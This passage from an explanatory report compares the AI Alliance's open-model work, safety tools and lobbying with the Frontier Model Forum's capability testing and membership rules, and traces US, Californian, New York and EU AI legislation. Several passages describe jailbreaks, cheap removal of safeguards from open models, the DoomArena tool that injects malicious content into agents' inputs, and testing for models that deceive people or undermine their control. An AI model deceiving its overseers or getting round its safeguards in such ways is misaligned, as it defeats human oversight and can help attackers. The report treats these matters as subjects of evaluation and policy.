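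Each participant may also fine-tune the shared model into a version that it alone owns. Nguyen called this design "N+1", for one base model and any number of local versions. He said it would protect participants from losing access because "somebody changed their business model or their strategy". Participants can contribute data on different terms. One might publish its data, another might let the consortium train on its data but not redistribute it, and a third might share only changes to the weights. They may also reserve some data for their own versions.

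Data that stays in place can still leak, because changes to a model's weights can reveal something about the examples that produced them. On the technical website for *Project Tapestry*, the AI Alliance asks a security group to analyse such leaks and define protections. One candidate is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that an outsider can learn little about any one record. The noise can also make the model less accurate.

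Tapestry's participants may also have limited control over its models. In June 2026 the AI Alliance described a base model "developed centrally", and the technical website shows a plan to start with an existing open-weight model. Participants will therefore not have shaped the original training of their first base, which is what LeCun wants to change. The consortium intends to build its own base later. Even then, a participant could leave with a copy of the weights but could not make the reviewers accept its changes, so its influence would depend largely on who appointed the reviewers. The Alliance has promised a board of representatives from the major contributors and scheduled the project's first governance arrangements for the stage that began in September.

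#### What exists so far

BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian AI developer, agreed in June to lead India's part in the project. The Alliance also announced that Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT were taking part. Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, praised the project. The announcement included no figures for anyone's contribution of money or computing power.

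On 1 September the Alliance completed its first trials, which it called Milestone Zero. BharatGen, Monash University in Australia and sites in Sydney and Virginia trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. When one site lost its connection, others kept training locally with the latest update available. The trials show that the basic method can work between separate institutions, but four sites are too few to show that it can produce a leading model.

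The trials also showed how difficult it could be to add more sites. When the researchers halved the number of times the sites combined their weights, but kept the total amount of training the same, the result was about a third worse. Combining weights often means sending a lot of data over long distances, because an advanced model has a very large number of weights and the sites may be on different continents. The Indian site also had more processors and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and used only a couple of its partner's updates. In a larger consortium, the best-equipped members could similarly learn little from the others, whose data is the main reason to collaborate.

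The result for cultural adaptation was more disappointing. After the researchers further trained a model on material from a particular culture, its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. In June the Alliance had said it had already made progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. The September result suggests that survey answers are poor evidence for such claims. To its credit, the Alliance published the failure alongside its successes.

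A second round of trials, Milestone One, was due to run from September to November. The researchers planned to add more sites, work on the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and turn draft rules for data into a framework that partners could sign. OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, joined for this round, as did Common Crawl, which collects web pages for researchers and AI developers, and the GSMA, the mobile phone operators' association. Common Crawl welcomed the project but warned that managing its data responsibly would be "a big challenge". In October, India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026) reported that Australian researchers had joined, though Monash had already taken part in the first trials.

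As of 30 November, the project page had no results for Milestone One and no finished base model. The Alliance planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to try Tapestry models in industry and government in the first half of 2027. It hoped to attempt a model on the scale of the leading labs' from summer 2027, but only if it had enough computing power, data and money.

### The 2026 fundraising campaign

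The two bodies set joint targets for 2026. They wanted more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, as well as 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing. A GPU-year is the work one AI chip does in a year. They also wanted 500 organisations and 10,000 individuals to contribute to open-source AI, and a wider network of 250,000 people.

Only two of the five targets have figures that roughly measure progress. The Alliance had 205 member organisations in July, 41% of the target of 500, but this probably overstates progress because an organisation can be a member without contributing to a project. In November the Alliance described its community as "50K-strong", which is a fifth of the planned network if the Alliance counts both the same way.

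The Association set out its targets for money and computing power without saying how much of either it had raised. The trials in September show that some partners supplied computing power, but not how much. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the Alliance is close to having the resources it would need to train a leading model in 2027.

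## What does each side do in the name of safety?

The AI Alliance works on safety alongside models, data and software, while the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) now works only on safety. In 2023 the FMF's founders also planned to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, but the three mandates in its *Our mission* all concern safety and security. The FMF concentrates on severe harm to the public, especially from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

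### The FMF's members, money and publications

Amazon and Meta joined the FMF in May 2024, so Meta belonged to both groups less than six months after it helped launch the Alliance. The other members were the founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each of the six companies had one seat on the board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and four of the six directors worked in policy or public affairs at their companies. Chris Meserole is the FMF's executive director. Like the Alliance's trade association, the FMF is a 501(c)(6) body, but it says it does not lobby.

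The FMF has changed its definition of a frontier model. A general-purpose model now counts if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop such models or deploy them at scale.

Members' fees fund the FMF. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, very little for a group that includes some of the world's richest companies. Programmes accounted for 55% of its spending in one of those years and 61% in the other, and most of the rest went on administration.

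The AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers, has a separate budget of $12 million. The FMF's four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. They work on biological and cyber risks, deceptive behaviour by AI systems, evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. The FMF took over the fund after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

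Two of the grants paid for tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. It had not released them by the end of 2025, because reviewers were still considering whether the material could help an attacker.

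By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Most give guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting models from theft and misuse, or writing a safety framework, which is a company's plan for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The forum's members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats to their models.

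### How the FMF wants developers to test a model

The first technical report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), covers how developers assess whether a model could help someone cause a disaster, which they have to do before release. They test whether it can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks, and whether it can do AI research autonomously. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control of it.

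The developer first works with specialists to describe how an attack might happen. It can then choose from three kinds of assessment, each more demanding than the one before:

1. A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an earlier model. If the earlier model was safe enough to release without safeguards, and the new one consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may decide that it needs no further biological tests. The comparison takes a few days.
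2. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that most would-be attackers lack. If experts think that laboratory work is what stops novices from making a biological weapon, the testers find out whether the model can guide a novice through it. This takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.
3. A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of an attack. Novices attempt a safe substitute for the real task, some with the model and others with only ordinary online resources.

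A model's "uplift" is the difference in success rates between people who have the model in a threat simulation and people who don't. If 30 of 100 people completed the task with the model and 10 of 100 completed it without, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. To estimate risk from this, the developer must also judge how many people might attempt an attack and how likely they would be to succeed outside the experiment. The FMF acknowledges that there is no agreed method for doing this.

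The testers also need a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions. A model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it, and even an attacker with few resources might get the answer through a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing safeguards) or simple fine-tuning. Testing a less restricted version matters even more for open-weight models. For these models, a bottleneck assessment can show that the main obstacles to an attack would remain "even if a model were widely shared".

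A reassuring result can still be wrong if experts picked the wrong bottleneck, an attacker combines two models with different strengths, or someone later invents a tool that makes the model more capable. The FMF therefore suggests that developers might treat results as valid for a limited time. A developer that discovers a danger after releasing a closed model can still add safeguards, but the FMF warns that this helps mainly with gradual harm, not with a sudden disaster.

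The FMF presents all this as a description of current practice, mostly among its own members, not as a set of rules. Most frontier developers keep their testers separate from the team that builds the model. They "may" also separate the testers from the executives who decide whether to release it, and those executives can typically stop a release or a training run. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds. When early results suggest little risk, a company may begin a limited release before it finishes testing.

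### The AI Alliance's safety tools

The AI Alliance starts from the needs of businesses, which it argues will not deploy AI applications they don't trust to behave as expected. In its *AI Safety, Governance, and Education*, safety includes ordinary cybersecurity, the suppression of undesirable content, and compliance with regulations and social norms. The Alliance prefers the broader term "trustworthiness", which also covers factual accuracy and whether an application does its job.

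The leaders of the Alliance's trust and safety working group also wanted to address catastrophic risks. Spisak, Wampler and Bnayahu, who worked for Meta and IBM, wrote that experts on CBRN weapons and explosives had no central place to combine their ideas and were not working with specialists in generative AI. Developers of open models also had no usual place to test them for a growing range of harms. They called this a key reason for creating the Alliance. They invited researchers to propose new evaluations on subjects from political bias to weapons, and offered selected projects publicity and unspecified resources.

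The Alliance's current projects are mostly about applications. The *AI Trust and Safety User Guide* introduces the subject to developers and managers new to it. Evaluation Is for Everyone helps developers find suitable tests, and the Evaluation Reference Stack packages the software that runs them. *The Evaluation Reference Stack* describes its intended users as business developers "who are usually not evaluation experts". The Alliance builds the stack from widely used tools, which partly answers the analyst Andy Thurai's complaint at the launch that good tools already existed, since many developers do not know which to choose or how to run them together.

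The Alliance also lists tools for researchers. DoomArena tests the security of AI agents, systems that take actions such as browsing websites or changing files. It inserts malicious content into the information an agent receives while it works. The researcher decides which parts of the system the attacker can reach, which attack to use and what counts as success. The researcher can then compare defences and see how much each one reduces the agent's usefulness. *CUBE* (2026) proposes a common format for agent benchmarks, so that researchers can adapt a benchmark once and run it on any compatible platform.

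### Testing a healthcare chatbot

The project Testing Generative AI Agent Applications shows the Alliance's approach most clearly. Well-known benchmarks cover a broad subject, such as mathematics, and usually produce a single score. The AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks* explains that they rarely show whether a particular application does its job. The project therefore teaches developers to write "unit benchmarks", each a small set of questions and correct answers about one kind of behaviour.

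The main example is a chatbot that sorts messages from patients. It must label each message as an emergency, a request for a repeat prescription or something else, and tell patients with an emergency to call for help at once. To create the test, the developer gives a language model some sample messages, such as "I have trouble breathing", and asks for at least 100 more with the correct labels. A model then rates each message and label from 1 (bad) to 5 (great) and explains its rating. The developer can send the resulting messages to the chatbot to see whether it chooses the right labels.

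The AI Alliance's *The Healthcare ChatBot Example Application and Exercises* gives the ratings from one run:

| Test set | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 11 | 12 | 168 | 191 |
| Repeat prescriptions | 0 | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Other messages | 4 | 1 | 168 | 173 |
| All | 15 | 13 | 444 | 472 |

The judge gave 94% of the pairs the top rating, but it was rating the test questions, so this does not yet show whether the chatbot is safe. It is also weak evidence that the questions are good. For simplicity, the developers used the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, to write and judge the pairs, so it could easily have missed its own mistakes. The emergency messages, where an error could be fatal, received the most low ratings. According to the judge, some were ambiguous or did not describe emergencies.

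A hospital would need doctors to check those cases. The Alliance says that the example is only for teaching and that nobody should use it in real healthcare. Its instructions for fitting the tools into a company's normal software testing were unfinished, with several headings followed only by "TODO".

### Data with a known origin

The Alliance treats the origin of training data as a safety matter too. A model may reproduce private, confidential or copyrighted material from its training data, and developers often cannot tell where a public dataset came from. The Alliance's Open Trusted Data Initiative also aims to check that each stated licence is valid for the whole dataset.

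To build its catalogue, the initiative examined the descriptions of about 554,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The AI Alliance's *The Dataset Catalog* reports what was left at each stage on 24 October 2025:

- About 493,000 datasets had descriptions that the initiative's software could read.
- Some 123,000 of these named a licence.
- After corrections to faulty licence links, 109,000 had a licence that the initiative could identify.
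- The catalogue includes the 95,000 whose licences allow open use.

Only 17% of the original datasets therefore reached the catalogue. Three-quarters of the originals with readable descriptions named no licence, so the initiative has found a problem for anyone who trains models on public data. But it had not yet checked the descriptions against the data. Someone could upload copyrighted books under an open licence they had no right to grant, and the dataset would still qualify. For now the catalogue is a useful list of stated licences, but developers still have to check the data themselves.

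### Who uses the work?

There is little sign that many outside developers use the Alliance's safety tools. In August 2026, Good First Issue's *The-AI-Alliance repositories* showed 18 stars for the Alliance's evaluation project and 16 for its data initiative on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Stars are like bookmarks, and not everyone who uses a project leaves one, but popular projects have thousands. Developers had updated both projects that summer, so neither was abandoned.

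Common Corpus, a dataset in the Alliance's open data collection, had about 55,400 downloads. It belongs to Pleias, a member that contributes to the data initiative, and people may well have found it without the Alliance's help. Another dataset in the collection, the training data for the semiconductor model SemiKong, had eight downloads.

The FMF's influence is also hard to measure. All six members had published safety frameworks by April 2025, when the FMF released its report on capability assessments. The report drew on those frameworks, so the companies had at least some influence on the FMF. The FMF's guidance may have helped members improve their tests or agree on common terms, but the frameworks alone do not prove that it did.

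### Differences between the two programmes

| | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Main harms | CBRN weapons, severe cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or deceive people | Inaccurate, biased or offensive output, insecure applications, and data of unclear origin |
| Who acts | The model's developer, mostly before release | Anyone who builds an application, throughout its development |
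| What is public | Reports and some tests, but not the most sensitive findings | Code, guides, example results and dataset records |
| What members must do | Publish guidelines on risk, show that they have safety reviews, and fund the FMF for at least three years | Follow the Alliance's rules when working on its projects |

The harms the groups address overlap more than the table shows. DoomArena could help the developer of a powerful agent, and the FMF's members also sell applications that need to be accurate. The FMF works less on loss of control than on weapons and cyberattacks, though it published a brief in January 2026 on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning.

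The FMF has good reason to keep some findings private, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological attack could teach an attacker what to ask. In March 2025 the FMF proposed sorting the results of biological tests into three groups: those for the public, those for trusted experts and those a company should keep to itself. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the most serious results, and a company could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing one. The Alliance can be more open because material such as a list of badly labelled patient messages would not help anyone plan an attack.

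Only the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) sets requirements for members' own products. The FMF's *Membership* requires a company to have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment" and to support third-party evaluations. These conditions go well beyond the Alliance's, but they let the company decide how much risk is too much. A member could carry out every review, find a serious danger and release the model anyway without clearly breaking the membership criteria.

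### What each side can say against the other

Supporters of open models can object that the FMF is a small club setting its own standards in private. Yann LeCun made a similar complaint in 2023, saying that leading companies trusted only themselves to build AI safely. The objection has some force because only companies able to build or deploy frontier models at scale can join, their representatives fill the board, and the FMF's guidance is largely based on what they already do. A practice that suits all six companies could become the accepted standard even if independent experts would want something stricter.

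In reply, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can point to the outsiders it involves. Its biology working group met external experts every two months, and its report on capability assessments drew on work by the British and American governments' AI institutes and by METR, an independent model evaluator. The FMF's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) discusses having outsiders examine a developer's safety claims using different methods from the developer's own. The FMF has also invited public comments, until 21 December 2026, on *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a draft scale for rating the severity of failures in a model's safeguards.

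So outsiders have a role in the standards, but only as advisers. The Alliance has made a different choice. Spisak and his co-authors wrote that their goal was "NOT to create a standard" for evaluations, and they planned to pass some of the best tests to MLCommons, which includes both companies and academics. That would give more people a say, although MLCommons could not make developers use the tests either.

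The opposite objection is that tools for application builders do nothing about the most dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will go to the underlying model rather than a hospital's chatbot, and if the model's weights are public, they can run it without the hospital's safeguards. Only the developer could have prevented this, by not publishing the weights. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* does not address the decision to publish. Its examples of unacceptable output are hate speech and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

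The Alliance's defenders can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that a model can pass every test for weapons and still tell a patient with chest pain that the prescription is ready. The FMF's assessments were not meant to catch that mistake, and the company that built the chatbot is best placed to find it. Nick Clegg of Meta also argued at the Alliance's launch that open development lets more people work on safety. That is plausible for faults that many users can recognise and report, but less so for weapons, where few people know enough to test properly and those who do may not be free to publish the results.

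The objection is strongest for open models from small developers. A threat simulation needs volunteers, specialists and often a laboratory, which a university or start-up may not be able to afford. This is similar to the problem that Spisak and his colleagues hoped the Alliance would solve. When the Alliance surveyed 100 members at the end of 2024 and asked what its questions had missed, their answers included autonomous agents and systemic risk.

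The AI Alliance now lists five projects under safety and governance, none of which is mainly about testing models for weapons risks or loss of control. A small developer preparing to publish a model's weights may find more help from the frontier labs' side, since SecureBio has made the Virology Capabilities Test available to safety teams and academic researchers. The test would measure how much the model knows about handling viruses, but the developer would still have to decide what score was too high.

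## Which laws and rules has each side fought for?

IBM published a policy position on the day the AI Alliance launched. In it, Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab recommended "precision regulation" of AI's uses, whether the model is open or closed, and opposed licensing schemes. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* noted that the Alliance's goals repeated much of IBM's language.

The AI Alliance has since lobbied in its own name, opposing bills and commenting on draft guidance. Its trade association, the AI Alliance Association, aims to advocate "independently and assertively" for open-source AI. In a 2024 comment on federal guidance, the Alliance wrote that it did not mean to reflect the views of any particular member, so its objections are poor evidence of the views of individual members such as CERN or Yale.

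The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says it does not lobby, and its members write to governments on their own behalf. Meta has belonged to both the FMF and the AI Alliance since May 2024, so its letters don't represent only one side.

### The federal inquiry into open weights

In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights, which the Commerce Department assigned to one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In February 2024 the NTIA asked the public about the risks, benefits and possible regulation of "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful models that people could use to cause serious harm. The NTIA could not ban anything itself, but a recommendation to restrict open weights could have become the basis for a law.

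The NTIA received 362 comments on open model weights, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The AI Alliance announced its comment in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment* and later summarised it as a case for the benefits of open models and shared research. Hugging Face (2024), a founding member of the Alliance, filed a separate comment.

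MLCommons, another founding member, was more neutral. It thought the market had room for both companies that published their weights and companies that did not, and its AI safety working group included both. It still asked the government to preserve developers' ability to release weights, partly because researchers use open models to develop safety benchmarks.

In a July 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but collect and evaluate evidence about risks and be ready to act quickly. The AI Alliance welcomed the report and quoted both parts approvingly, which suggests that it did not object in principle to government action against a specific, proven risk.

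A less prominent dispute that summer concerned voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In its draft, NIST advised developers to ensure that, after release, they could monitor how people used a model, moderate its behaviour and withdraw access, which only the developer of a closed model can do. The Alliance called the advice "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models" and asked NIST to assign each task to whoever could best carry it out.

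It argued that the risk of a technical task depends on its use. Summarising a restaurant's lunch menu carries little risk, while summarising threats from a terrorist organisation carries a lot. The company that builds the application knows which one it is doing. This is a good argument about honest businesses, but not about criminals who download the weights.

The Alliance also asked NIST to judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what existing technology already allows. It defended open models by citing the frontier labs' own group, the FMF, and recommended that NIST build on the FMF's guidance for safety evaluations. The FMF had been more cautious, writing that evaluators should consider marginal risk "in many cases." NIST's second draft, in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk and on how the guidance applied to open models.

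### California's SB 1047

The fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 was much more public. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in early 2024 to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. From 2026 it would also have to hire an independent auditor every year.

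The shutdown duty alarmed supporters of open models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, argued that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies they do not control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) traces how the text changed. An amendment of 20 June limited the duty for derivatives to those the developer controlled, but did not add that limit for "a covered model", so Li's reading was not absurd. The final version removed the ambiguity by applying the limit to both covered models and derivatives. Staff of the California State Assembly had meanwhile told the open-source community to "rest easy", since no downloaded model would contain a permanent kill switch.

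#### Who would have been liable for an altered model?

Liability was a harder problem for open models than shutdown. Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and publishes the weights. A programmer downloads a copy and spends $1,000 fine-tuning it until it no longer refuses to help with hacking. A criminal then uses the altered copy to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text, liability would have worked as follows:

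1. The original model is a covered model because it exceeds both thresholds.
2. The attack is a critical harm if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. It does not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information in public sources other than covered models and their derivatives.
3. The programmer has no duties as a developer. Someone who fine-tunes a covered model becomes a developer only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.
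4. The company does not have to shut down the altered copy, because it does not control it.
5. The company did have to take reasonable care before release to prevent critical harms, and to test what other people could do by modifying the model. If it failed to do so, California's attorney general could sue it.

So only the company could have been liable as a developer under SB 1047. The programmer and the criminal could still face charges or lawsuits under other laws.

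The damage alone would not have made the company liable. The court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that had tested its model only with the safeguards intact would therefore have had a weak defence. Its defence would have been much better if it had removed the safeguards itself, tested the result and found that the model gave attackers no serious help, even if that conclusion turned out to be wrong.

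If the attorney general won, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $15 million and $45 million in this example. The state could also seek compensation and punitive damages. The company could not use its licence to shift its liability to users, because the bill declared such terms void.

An apparent mistake in the wording might have helped the company. Many of a developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", but the definition included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the programmer's $1,000 copy was not literally a derivative. However, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, described a derivative as any copy or modified version. The attorney general could also have argued that the original model had materially enabled the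 attack.

The table shows how the result would change with what the programmer did.

| What the programmer does | Status of the copy | Is the programmer a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it unchanged | Derivative | No |
| Fine-tunes it for $1,000 | Not literally a derivative, though probably meant to be one | No |
| Fine-tunes it for $12 million, with 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Derivative | No |
| Fine-tunes it for $12 million, with 4 × 10²⁵ operations | New covered model | Yes |

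In the last case, the programmer would have had to write a protocol, test the new model and take reasonable care before releasing it. This was an improvement for developers of open models, because Brookings notes that under the 16 May version, someone could alter another company's model without limit and never take over liability for it.

The bill also partly met the marginal-risk standard that the Alliance wanted from NIST, since it excluded harm from information that was already easy to find. But the exclusion did not apply to information from other covered models, so a developer could not have excused a dangerous release by pointing out that a competitor's equally large model gave the same instructions.

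#### Anthropic breaks with the other labs

The AI Alliance raised concerns about the bill in May 2024 and later publicly supported a veto. It argued that the bill would place "undue burdens" on open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. Few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training, so the bill would have affected most of them only indirectly, if a company such as Meta stopped publishing weights to avoid liability. Critics also raised this possibility in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*.

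Meta made a similar case. Rob Sherman, one of its policy executives, complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of standards that did not yet exist, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and Mozilla (2024) also objected in a joint letter of 8 August. They accepted that safety was a shared responsibility but asked lawmakers to divide it proportionately.

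Two big developers of closed models also opposed the bill. Google warned that it would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI (2024) stated its opposition in a letter to Wiener and said it supported federal regulation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), these companies and their trade associations mainly objected that the bill would regulate how companies develop models instead of the harm that people cause with them. IBM had taken a similar position at the Alliance's launch.

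Anthropic (2024), by contrast, said in July that it would support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes, but not as it stood. It wanted companies to publish safety protocols and tell the truth about them, but to decide for themselves what the protocols contained. It also wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it, even if someone else had partly caused it.

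To justify this, Anthropic contrasted an AI model with a laptop. A manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from planning an attack on its laptop, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help. This argument is much stronger for closed models. If anyone who downloads a model can remove that training for a few dollars, its developer is closer to the laptop maker's position and could reliably protect itself only by withholding a model with dangerous capabilities. Supporters of the bill could accept that result for a model that helps people build weapons, but the difference between open and closed models explains why the same liability rule worried Meta more than Anthropic.

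Lawmakers adopted several of Anthropic's proposals. They dropped a section on uniform pricing and a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division. They made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. They also limited most fines to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat. Brookings thought the limit on fines greatly weakened the bill, though the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Lawmakers kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days.

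They also rejected Anthropic's threshold for fine-tuning, which was the greater of $10 million and 10% of the original model's cost. For the $150 million model in the example, the threshold would have been $15 million, so the programmer who spent $12 million would have had no duties as a developer, however much computing power the work used.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, but its position put it at odds with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which were also members of the FMF.

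OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which does not fit Yann LeCun's 2023 claim that leading labs were seeking regulation to suppress open source. Some opponents made the same charge against the bill. One statement in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, called it "a play for regulatory capture". But the bill was milder than the licensing agency OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for in 2023, and it required no licensing. OpenAI could consistently want federal rules and reject state ones, but it was not using this bill to exclude open competitors.

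#### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message, Newsom (2024) wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said California might need to act alone if Congress did not.

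Newsom did not mention open source. Acting on his first objection would have been awkward for the Alliance, because a law that also covered small, specialised models could have applied to many more of its members. His second objection resembles IBM's preference for regulating uses, but many other opponents shared it.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union had already adopted its AI Act by then. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from these duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

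The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is one-tenth of SB 1047's computing threshold, and the Act sets no minimum cost. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack, even if it gives the weights away.

The Alliance later cited the exemption as a model for California. It wrote in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* that the EU recognised the competitive performance of open models by exempting them. This leaves out the systemic-risk limit, under which the most capable open models must still meet the EU's strictest duties. Those models are the most likely to match the leading closed ones.

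In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to show they complied with the Act. Of the Alliance's two main founders, IBM signed and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed, so Meta was the only member of the FMF that did not.

Mistral also publishes its models' weights, and it signed too, so publishing weights did not force a company to refuse. The Act still applied to Meta after it refused, and Meta would have to show in some other way that it was following the law.

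### California tries again, and New York follows

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise California on frontier models. They published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. Li, who had opposed the bill, co-wrote the report, and Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, reviewed the draft.

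In feedback posted on 20 May, the Alliance asked the group to explain why California needed new AI laws when existing ones already covered many problems. It also complained that the draft treated open source only as a matter of transparency and neglected its other benefits. It repeated the argument it had made to NIST that the same task can carry different risks, this time contrasting a restaurant menu with a patient's symptoms. It also asked California to encourage developers to publish weights, data and evaluation methods.

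When asked where scientists were struggling to reach agreement, the Alliance listed five sets of open models that it promoted, for subjects such as semiconductors and biomedicine. This was less useful to the group than the Alliance's other answers. It showed that open collaboration can produce specialised models, but it did not help the group decide how much evidence of catastrophic risk should justify a law. In a 2025 analysis, California State Assembly staff quoted a warning that early action might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence might make it impossible to prevent the harm.

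New York's legislature was considering the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at the same time. On 10 June, the AI Alliance Association (2025) told the legislature's leaders that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in the state. The Association argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could neither foresee nor prevent. Developers might then prohibit New York companies from using their models, it said, leaving those companies to pay for closed models or use outdated ones.

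The Association also attacked parts of the bill that had little to do with open weights. It called the amount of computing used in training an arbitrary measure of risk, a criticism with some merit, since developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. It dismissed the required safety protocol as "busy work", which is harder to reconcile with the Alliance's own case for openness. A developer can publish its weights and still keep its safety tests private, and outsiders could learn from a published protocol what the developer had checked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to California's new law.

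That law was SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or make them liable for harm that others cause with altered copies. In the example of the power grid, the company could face a penalty for failing to publish its framework or for lying about its safety work, but not just because someone had misused its weights.

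Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The law resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which called for companies to publish protocols and be honest about them, but it leaves out shared liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone could let companies adopt "very weak" practices and face little consequence beyond public disapproval. Leaving out shared liability benefited developers of open models most, because they have the least control over what happens after their models are released.

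Federal policy had meanwhile moved towards the Alliance's position. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan that July. The AI Alliance (2025) had commented on the plan in March.

### Outcomes and influence

| Contest | Positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA inquiry, 2024 | The Alliance, Hugging Face and MLCommons defended the release of open weights | The NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being and recommended monitoring |
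| NIST guidance on misuse, 2024 | The Alliance opposed advice that open developers could not follow, and cited the FMF on marginal risk | NIST put more emphasis on marginal risk and open models in its second draft |
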